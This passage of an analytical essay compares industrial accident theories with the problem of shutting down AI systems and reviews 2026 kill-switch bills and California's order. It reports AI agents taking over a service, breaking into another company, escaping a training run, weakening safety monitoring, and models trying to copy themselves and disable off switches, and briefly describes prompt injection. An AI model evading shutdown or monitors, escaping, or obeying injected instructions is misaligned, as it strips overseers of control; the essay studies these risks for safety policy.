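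The data solve only part of the problem, because a pilot has a precise rule and less than a minute to act, whereas most of the people in the eight cases had a vague rule or none, an ambiguous alarm, and longer to think. Nobody has a comparable figure for how often control room operators shut a system down when an alarm might be real. More cases like Davis-Besse would help. Relief valves had stuck open nine times at plants with Babcock & Wilcox reactors before Three Mile Island, and none of those events ended in a meltdown. A study of how all nine crews found the leak would probably teach us more about stopping in time than another study of the Three Mile Island crew.

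Some findings don't depend on a fair sample. One accident is enough to show that an emergency shutdown can add power to a reactor, or that people can abandon a stop rule as soon as someone offers an explanation. But we can't tell from a handful of disasters how often such things happen.

### Are such accidents inevitable?

Perrow built his theory of normal accidents around Three Mile Island. *High reliability organizations* (2019), an essay on the dispute, quotes his verdict: "The system caused the accident, not the operators". In *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island*, Perrow called the industry's new training and better equipment "useful, if minor, steps".

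Perrow argued that when parts of a system interact in ways nobody planned, the people on the spot need freedom to act on what they see. But when one event quickly triggers the next, somebody at the centre needs to coordinate, because an operator who acts alone may upset the rest of the system. He thought an organisation could not do both well, so he would expect stops in systems with both features to come too late or do unexpected harm, whoever has the authority to order them.

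Rochlin, La Porte and other researchers at Berkeley disagreed. They studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and power grids, and called them high-reliability organisations because they seemed to have so few accidents. *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (Dietterich, 2018) summarises the habits that researchers found in these organisations. Staff treat a long run without failures as a sign that they are not looking hard enough. They consider several explanations for an odd reading, practise for surprises, and let anyone halt operations. On this view, people will stop a failing system in time if their organisation has trained them to doubt reassuring explanations and supports them when they act.

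Dulac and colleagues think the researchers picked easy cases. Air traffic control keeps aircraft far apart and divides the sky into sectors, which leaves time to correct a mistake before it spreads. The aircraft carriers were operating in peacetime, and their crews could delay or cancel flying in bad weather without serious consequences. A sailor who halts the flight deck in those conditions gives up very little, so his willingness to do it is weak evidence about what a pipeline operator would do. Dulac and colleagues also reject Perrow's pessimism, because he considered mainly backup equipment, which adds complexity. Designers can also remove a hazard or separate the parts of a system so that a fault cannot spread.

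The choice of organisations is also a problem. According to Bourrier (2011), the researchers decided in advance which organisations counted as highly reliable, using a set of characteristics they had drawn up. Because this research selected for success and books about disasters select for failure, neither can be used to estimate how often organisations with the recommended habits still have accidents.

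### Sagan's test

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tried to test both theories on American nuclear weapons. These should have been a favourable case for high reliability theory, because the military had money, strict discipline and every reason to avoid an accidental war. Sagan found evidence of a series of close calls in formerly classified archives.

During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, a guard in Minnesota shot at a bear climbing a fence, mistaking it for an intruder, and the alarm at an air base in Wisconsin wrongly signalled that war might have begun. Pilots ran to their aircraft, and an official drove onto the runway to stop them. Three days later, someone loaded a test tape simulating a Soviet attack at a radar site just as a satellite appeared near Cuba. Commanders heard that an attack was under way, and learned otherwise only when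 no explosion came.

Sagan credited the escapes to individual good sense, restraint by people outside the organisation and luck, and thought they counted against high-reliability theory. Its defenders could reply that an official stopping aircraft on a runway is what they would predict. Such escapes can't settle the argument unless both sides agree beforehand whether to count them as successes.

In these nuclear episodes, doubting the alarm was the safe habit, whereas at Enbridge the same habit kept the oil flowing. A pipeline operator who believes a false alarm loses a day's revenue, but a nuclear commander who believes one could start the war it was meant to warn of, which puts C/L close to 1.

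### Does Three Mile Island fit Perrow's theory?

Andrew Hopkins, an Australian safety researcher, challenged Perrow's theory on its strongest case, Three Mile Island. In *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?*, Hopkins (2001) argued that the accident was not "normal" in Perrow's sense and that management failures, especially in passing on information, explain it well. He accepted Perrow's wish to take the blame off the operators but thought his own explanation did that equally well. His earlier comment, *The limits of normal accident theory*, also objected that the theory covers very few accidents and defines its terms too loosely to be sure which ones.

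Much in the record supports him. Babcock & Wilcox lost the warning from Davis-Besse and also did not tell its customers about the nine stuck valves. At Three Mile Island, analysts with no nuclear background screened reports from other plants. Their summaries could take months to reach the training department, which held one two-hour class a year on events elsewhere.

Two engineers, Dunn and Michelson, had worked out at their desks why the water level would rise, many months before the accident, but the crew couldn't understand it in the control room at four in the morning. Perrow's defenders can say that this is exactly the kind of interaction that baffles a crew, and that someone looking back will always find a lost memo, which is hindsight bias again. Three Mile Island was a normal accident if that only means one that baffles the operators, but Hopkins is right that it wasn't if the term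 means one that nobody could have foreseen.

### Which side the stopping decisions favour

Perrow's theory fits Chernobyl best. The xenon, the withdrawn rods and the graphite together turned the emergency shutdown into a hazard, and the crew had no way of knowing this. Knight fits fairly well, since the repair spread the fault, though disconnecting the system would still have worked.

Perrow's theory of normal accidents fits half of the cases poorly. Challenger could have waited on its pad, Enbridge's pipeline could have stayed shut, OpenAI could have left its tests off, and the platforms near Piper could have stopped pumping at any time. The decision-makers had slack but did not use it. These accidents look preventable, but they don't refute Perrow, who never claimed that most accidents were normal ones.

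High-reliability research explains these cases better. Thiokol's engineers stopped arguing when they felt nobody was listening, and Enbridge's staff held to one interpretation for most of a night. But the freedom to stop was not enough for Enbridge's operator or for most airline pilots. A supporter of the theory could answer that those organisations lacked some other good habit, but the theory's list of good habits is so long that an investigator can nearly always find one missing after an accident.

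*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) describes an attempt by Shrivastava and colleagues to reconcile the theories by considering how organisations change over time. In their account, an organisation begins with good habits, but staff gradually depart from the written procedures because the shortcuts work. The organisation copes until an emergency demands the close coordination it has lost. Enbridge fits this account well, since its staff had grown used to exceeding the ten-minute limit long before the accident.

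Shrivastava and colleagues also argue that an accident's inevitability matters little if the accident isn't expected within the system's lifetime. If the chance of a disaster is 1 in 1,000 each year, a plant that runs for 40 years has about a 4% chance of having one. At 1 in 50, it has a 55% chance. Either plant would eventually have a disaster if it ran forever, but only the second is likely to have one during its working life. Better decisions about when to stop could move a plant's yearly risk from the second figure towards the first.

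It is harder than it seems to learn from an inquiry how to improve those decisions. Hopkins (2014) notes in *Issues in safety science* that finding the causes of one accident does not by itself show how to prevent the next, and that doing so takes evidence from outside the case. Dunn's rule for the emergency pumps had such evidence, because he had worked out how the reactor would behave at full power. Enbridge based its ten-minute rule on a single spill, and the rule failed when staff repeated the mistake.

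## What the accidents predict about switching off an AI, and what shutdown laws would change

In late 2023 OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, and took him back within days. Steve Newman, a software developer, saw this as a preview of what would happen if someone tried to switch off a dangerous AI. In Second Thoughts' *Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?*, he asks whether anyone would press a shutdown button, setting aside whether it would work.

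Newman's first prediction is that people will be reluctant to shut down an AI. A shutdown hurts people such as shareholders, employees and customers, who know exactly what they are losing, while the benefit is a lower chance of some unknown disaster, spread over everyone on Earth. When OpenAI's board fired Altman, senior staff were about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at $86 billion, and his departure would have ended the deal. People who stop in time also prevent the accident that would have proved them right. If NASA had delayed Challenger's launch, no explosion would have shown that the cold was dangerous.

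The next problem is delay. People can always find a reason to wait for one more forecast or analysis, and the waits add up until someone has to decide in a crisis. The mayor of New Orleans waited until the day before Hurricane Katrina arrived in 2005 to order a mandatory evacuation, and more than 70,000 people were unable to leave. In 2022 NASA kept hoping that a storm would miss its Artemis I rocket until it was too late to move the rocket indoors.

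Newman also thinks that shutting down a model would take much more than pressing a button. To shut down GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, engineers would have had to turn off ChatGPT, several services for software developers and an unknown number of internal experiments. Microsoft ran its own copies and would have had to shut those down too.

His evidence is a handful of stories, most of which ended badly, so it has the selection problem described in the previous section. Artemis is a useful exception, because the rocket survived the storm and flew within a week. One of Newman's readers interpreted the Altman story differently, replying that the firing did work at first, and that people turned against the board only when it failed to give a good reason. If so, whoever shuts down an AI will need to explain why. Thiokol's engineers couldn't prove their case on the night before the Challenger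 launch, and the evidence early in an AI incident may be no better.

The story does show that the five steps from the first section are incomplete, because the system also has to stay stopped. OpenAI's board reversed its decision. Enbridge restarted its pipeline twice, and OpenAI restarted its tests in July two days after finding that someone had taken over one of its services. In 2016 Microsoft switched off Tay, a chatbot that users had taught to post offensive messages, and accidentally switched it back on a week later.

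### Do AI companies drift like NASA did?

Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, make a broader argument. They think AI companies are prone to drift towards failure however capable their models become, and they name four mechanisms:

- production pressure, which shifts the burden of proof onto people who urge caution
- false assurance, when people treat a run without disasters as evidence of safety
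- structural secrecy, when the ordinary division of work keeps information from the people who need it
- erosion of independent oversight, when regulators come to rely on the companies they regulate.

They find these in the Challenger and Three Mile Island accidents and in two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019. In both crashes, software that relied on a single sensor kept pushing the aircraft's nose down after a faulty reading, and the pilots could not override it. Boeing employees had done much of the certification work for the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration. Managers at the agency had overruled objections from its own engineers.

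They argue that AI companies race each other for customers and treat good test scores and trouble-free releases as proof that the next model will be safe. The people who decide on releases may not listen to safety researchers. The companies also write, carry out and enforce most of their own safety policies, much as Boeing certified its own aircraft.

Their evidence for the AI half of the comparison comes from public resignations by safety researchers, published company policies and OpenAI's July break-in. They admit they have no "smoking gun", because the same facts would fit companies that are learning as they go. They also chose well-documented accidents, which can show how drift works but not how often it ends in disaster.

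The historical half also has a weak point. Barkett and colleagues write that in all three cases people raised concerns through the proper channels and were overruled through the proper processes. That roughly describes Challenger, but nobody overruled Bert Dunn, whose warning about the emergency pumps at reactors like Three Mile Island's got stuck between departments. He had already objected as clearly as anyone could, and he needed someone with a duty to answer. One of the paper's recommendations, that managers must reply to safety objections in writing, would have helped him.

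Barkett and colleagues propose telling drift from learning by what prompts a company to change its safety policies. A company that is learning would change them when it discovers something about safety, while a drifting company would loosen them in response to its competitors. By this test, OpenAI's thirty-minute rule looks like learning, since the company tightened its policy after a break-in, but this is only one revision.

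The security researcher Johann Rehberger makes a narrower claim, which Willison quotes at length in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*. AI agents often read web pages and emails written by strangers, and an attacker can use prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in that text that the agent may obey. Rehberger says companies let agents take important actions despite this risk and gradually stop asking a person to approve them, because "it worked last time". This is an expert's observation rather than a measurement. The danger he describes requires an attacker but not a misaligned AI. Each approval is also a chance to stop the agent, so a company that drops approvals to save time loses those chances.

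### Six predictions that could fail

An argument from analogy is hard to refute unless it leads to predictions. The table lists six predictions about AI companies drawn from the accidents, what would count against each, and how each compares with OpenAI's record from May to October 2026.

| Prediction | What would count against it | OpenAI's record |
|---|---|---|
| Staff will read early alarms as a known fault | They recognise a new kind of problem from the first alarms | Right on 5 July, unclear on 27 June, wrong for the long-running model |
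| Staff will carry on while the harm is uncertain | They stop before anyone knows of serious harm | Three decisions to carry on, four pauses |
| Staff will relax safeguards for tests | They remove only the safeguards that would spoil the test | Right in July |
| People will reargue stop rules during the event | They stop on time and argue afterwards | No rule to reargue in July, unknown in September |
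| Outsiders will often supply the decisive evidence | The company's own alerts lead to the stop | Wrong in July and September |
| The first stop will be incomplete | The first attempt stops everything | Right in July and September |

The first prediction best fits the events of 5 July, when staff treated a takeover by their own agents as a software flaw. On 27 June, the responders understood that agents were misusing an internal service but let the run continue, for reasons OpenAI has not published. Staff noticed that the model that could work alone for long periods was failing in new ways, and they paused access.

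The second prediction fails if it means that staff never stop early. OpenAI's record contains six stops or pauses:

1. It paused access to the long-running model.
2. It interrupted the tests on 5 July.
3. It stopped them again on 19 July.
4. It suspended some training for two weeks after the break-in.
5. It ended the September run by hand.
6. It then paused all work on its most capable models.

Four of these, all except the third and fourth, came when the known harm was small or uncertain, so OpenAI's staff clearly could stop early. But they also decided to carry on in late May, on 27 June and on 7 July. Both September pauses came after the July break-in had embarrassed the company, and the pause of 5 July lasted only two days.

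The prediction about tests is almost certain to come true, because nobody can measure how well a model hacks while a filter blocks hacking. It is informative only if staff remove more protection than the test requires, as OpenAI did by leaving out its monitors.

OpenAI had no fixed deadline until August. Staff probably missed the new deadline in September, but OpenAI has not said whether they were arguing over the rule.

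The accidents gave the prediction about outsiders little support, since outsiders ended only the Enbridge spill and possibly the trading at Knight. At OpenAI, internal alerts led to both stops. Outsiders did better at finding incidents that OpenAI had not disclosed, such as the posts on a German wiki.

Events supported the last prediction. In July OpenAI took ten days to find and shut down every version of the models involved, and in September the automatic stop failed. Newman deserves some credit, because he had warned almost three years earlier that there might be no full list of a model's copies. In a short story at the end of his essay, engineers fighting a rogue AI forget a copy of its knowledge base that they had kept for testing.

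### How little one company can prove

Anyone who writes such a list now already knows what happened at OpenAI, so a correct prediction is weaker evidence than it would have been in June. Newman's essay came before all the incidents. Barkett and colleagues cite OpenAI's August report on the break-in, so only the September escape can test their argument.

The sample is also only two stops. Even if only a quarter of first stops at AI companies were incomplete, two independent stops would both be incomplete about 6% of the time. These two weren't independent, because the same company made both within about nine weeks. Both also became public because something had gone wrong, and OpenAI wrote most of the record and decided which successes and failures to include.

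A proper test would need something like the flight data on unstable approaches, which let researchers count the landings that ended safely. OpenAI could publish how many alerts its thirty-minute rule has covered since August, and how many led to a pause on time. Two late pauses in five hundred alerts would make September look like bad luck, but two in five would suggest that the rule isn't working.

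### Why software should be easier to stop

An AI model does nothing once the machines running it stop, so switching it off doesn't require days of cooling, as a reactor does, or burning off 450 tonnes of gas. Restarting is usually easy too. Developers save the state of a training run at regular intervals, so a pause delays the run but loses little finished work.

Operators can also stop only part of a software system. Scribner reports that the software company MuleSoft sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a customer's entire account, partly by blocking the passwords and keys the agent needs. MuleSoft says the halt holds even if the agent tries to evade it, but this is the seller's claim about its own product.

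Small stops change the arithmetic from the first section. If a stop costs C and prevents the loss L with probability e, it is worth making when:

p > C/(eL)

Suppose halting one suspicious agent costs a thousandth as much as halting the whole model, but is a tenth as likely to prevent the loss. Halting the agent is then justified at a probability of real danger a hundred times lower than halting the model would require. Staff can therefore act on very weak evidence, as long as they are willing to halt more of the system if the first stop fails.

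Rehearsals are also easier. An AI company could stop a training run at a random time each week, check that it had stopped, and restart it. Such a drill might well have revealed the fault in OpenAI's automatic stop before 20 September.

But people do not always stop a system even when they would lose little by stopping it, as airline crews and OpenAI's July restart showed. The main advantage of software is that it can act automatically while people are still deciding.

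### Why an AI could be harder to stop

A pipeline operator has only one line to shut, but a popular model may run in dozens of places, as GPT-4 did. If it runs in 30 places and staff have a 99% chance of shutting down each copy, they have only a 74% chance of shutting down all of them. Stopping 29 of the 30 is nearly as good as stopping them all when the fault is an ordinary one, but not when the remaining copy can make more.

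An AI model becomes harder to switch off as more customers depend on it. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) notes the worry that businesses would lose a service they depend on if the government ordered a model to stop. Newman thinks that shutting down an AI built deeply into the economy could be like shutting off the internet. A company might reasonably switch off a new model on weak evidence, but two years later, when hospitals and banks rely on it, the same evidence may no longer seem enough. Newman would therefore keep such models out of critical systems and avoid depending on any one of them, though the firms selling them have strong reasons to want the opposite.

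Speed matters too. As at Knight Capital, even a short check can take too long, and OpenAI allows its staff half an hour.

The biggest difference between an AI and the systems in these accidents is that an AI may act to avoid being stopped. The Three Mile Island reactor gave its operators misleading readings, but it had no goal that a shutdown would frustrate. According to Semafor, advanced models know that someone might switch them off and have already been caught trying to copy themselves, hide their motives and disable the off switch. Scribner reports that researchers don't yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them. METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring system and found several previously unknown weaknesses, only some of which Anthropic has fixed.

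This possibility makes checking before stopping much riskier. Suppose an immediate stop would work with probability s₀, and a stop after a check would work with probability s₁, because the system has used the time to prepare. Checking first is worthwhile only if:

s₀ − s₁ < C(1 − p)/(pL)

For the plant in the first section, the right-hand side is about 11%. So if the check would lower the chance of a successful stop by more than 11 percentage points, stopping at once is better, even though more than 99% of alarms are false. A small stop can also warn the other copies. In Newman's story, the AI notices that some of its machines have gone offline and starts hiding the rest.

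OpenAI's known delays can all be explained in other ways. The outside investigators saw no sign that the July agents were trying to deceive people rather than the test's scorer. In October, though, OpenAI disclosed that agents had weakened its safety monitoring, so this kind of interference is no longer hypothetical.

In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed AI chips that run only with a valid licence, Scribner reports. If the licence had to be renewed regularly, the chips would stop unless someone decided to renew it. The think tank says existing versions need strengthening against tampering, and that countries with access to the chips would have to agree to require the feature.

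### The bills in Congress

The most detailed proposal for a legal off switch is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July as H.R. 9917. They cited the Hugging Face break-in, but the draft on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack. The draft was therefore not a response to the attack, which may be why the text fits it poorly.

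The draft covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI systems whose development used more than $100 million of computing power. These companies would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off its users and shut it down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to do any of these things after deciding that a "covered incident" had occurred and consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence.

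Covered incidents include an AI sabotaging a shutdown, hiding its actions from a monitor, or causing at least ten deaths or $100 million of damage. They also include any "loss-of-control scenario", in which the AI pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The order can come only after an incident, even if the incident did no harm.

That last category is very broad, because models often find unintended ways to score well on a task, and each case could arguably count as pursuing an unintended goal. Companies would have to report every covered incident within 15 days. Officials who received thousands of reports about cheating on programming tasks could soon learn to expect a harmless explanation, as Enbridge's analysts had.

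The definition is also too narrow, because it excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". The July agents were taking a structured test. A government lawyer could argue that the test ended once they had broken into another company, and OpenAI's lawyers could argue that it hadn't. Lawyers should not have to argue about this during an emergency. The draft also has no specific provision for stopping a model in training, which the September escape required.

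It handles disputes after an order much better. A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider and 60 days to ask a federal court to review the order. Asking the Secretary would not suspend the order, and the request would fail if the Secretary didn't answer within five days. So the system would stay off during the dispute, whereas Enbridge's staff restarted their pipeline while they were still arguing.

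A company that ignored an order could be fined up to $20 million a day. That is about $7.3 billion a year, so a company with more revenue than that from the model would lose more by stopping than by paying the fine. The government could also go to court to force the company to comply.

The sponsors argue that nobody should have to rely on a company's goodwill. In *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), Lieu calls it "imperative" that AI systems have a kill switch and that the government has clear authority to use it. One supporter quoted there points out that no law guarantees that the biggest developers can shut their systems down at all. Another expects companies that can reliably shut their systems down to release products faster and win riskier business. That may be true, but it isn't very reassuring, because a company that takes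 more risks will need to shut its systems down more often.

A rival bill from Republican senator John Kennedy, the AI Emergency Button Act, would also require a kill switch but would leave the companies in control of it, according to Stan. The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that on 16 September Kennedy asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. Rand Paul, also a Republican, blocked it. In WFMD's *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’* (2026), Paul says it would be "crazy" to regulate a whole industry in a day without hearing from the people in it, and Kennedy says his party has "no appetite" for acting.

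Neither bill has become law. In September, Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found no timetable for a vote on the Senate's AI bills, and Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, thought Congress had almost no chance left to act before the November elections. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

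### California's order

*Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order on 18 September that revived part of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier. The order told officials to work towards a kill switch for the most advanced models and regular tests of the switch, but it did not require companies to build one. CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026) describes the order as asking experts to consider the idea.

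Jason Goldman, one of the four experts Newsom chose, said the executive order dealt with "whether a model can be reliably shut down" (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order*, 2026). The recommendations that followed on 18 November go further. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists independent testing throughout a model's development, verified shutdown plans, and state power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

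Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) adds that the state would use this power when a company refused to act. Developers of large systems would have to show that they could shut those systems down, and would have to report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days. These are still recommendations. Legislators can introduce new bills from 7 December.

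### Which steps the laws would fix

The table compares the proposals with the five steps of a stop. For California it shows the November recommendations.

| Step | AI Kill Switch Act | AI Emergency Button Act | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| A signal appears | Companies report incidents within 15 days | Nothing reported | Independent testing, and reports within 48 hours |
| Someone reads it correctly | The Secretary decides whether it is a covered incident | Left to the company | Left to the company, then the state |
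| Someone has authority | The government gains it | The company keeps it | The state gains it if the company refuses |
| That person acts | The Secretary "may" order a stop | Left to the company | The state may order a stop |
| The stop works | Companies maintain a switch, and officials check that an order has been carried out | Companies build a switch | Companies demonstrate a shutdown |

All three proposals deal with the last step. That is useful, given how long OpenAI took to find its models. California's demonstrations are the best of these measures because they could expose a broken switch before anyone needs it. But experts doubt that any switch would be enough. Stan reports that large models run in data centres around the world that engineers designed to keep running when one part fails, and that the developer may not control all of them. And in six of the eight cases compared in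 the previous section, the main failure came at an earlier step.

The two proposals for government orders do address authority. Newman wants an independent body to hold the power to shut down an AI, much as a range safety officer can destroy a rocket that goes off course. Barkett and colleagues also want to separate the power to halt a system from the power to release it. An official has no shares in the company and no product to launch, so does not have those reasons to delay a shutdown.

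However, a range safety officer watches the rocket's path live and knows in advance which limits it must not cross. By contrast, the bill sets no limit beyond which an AI must be shut down, and the Secretary of Homeland Security would usually learn of a problem from the company.

The July dates show how much the length of the reporting deadline matters. If OpenAI had treated the alert of 27 June as a reportable incident, a 15-day deadline would have let it wait until 12 July, when the attack on Hugging Face was already under way. A 48-hour deadline would have required a report by 29 June. For the takeover found on 5 July, the 15-day deadline would have fallen on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, and the 48-hour deadline on 7 July, the day the tests resumed. A quick report could have led an outsider to question OpenAI just before the restart. But the staff who dismissed the first alert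 would probably not have thought it worth reporting.

Even a well-informed official would be too slow to stop an escape like September's, which lasted less than three hours. Government orders are suited to a company that refuses for days or weeks to stop, and OpenAI did not refuse.

Outside auditors might notice problems earlier. But according to Lost Coast Outpost, Rif Saurous of METR told California's Senate that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies so that they keep getting access. The panel therefore suggested that the state consider assigning auditors to companies instead of letting companies hire them.

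None of the proposals clearly requires companies to write a stop rule with a deadline, pause by default when nobody can show that an alert is false, or protect an employee whose precautionary stop proves unnecessary. California's verified shutdown plans could include all three, depending on how the legislature writes the law. Xavier Becerra, the state's governor-elect, has promised to move quickly on "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority". Neither would specify when the person on call at an AI company should stop a run.
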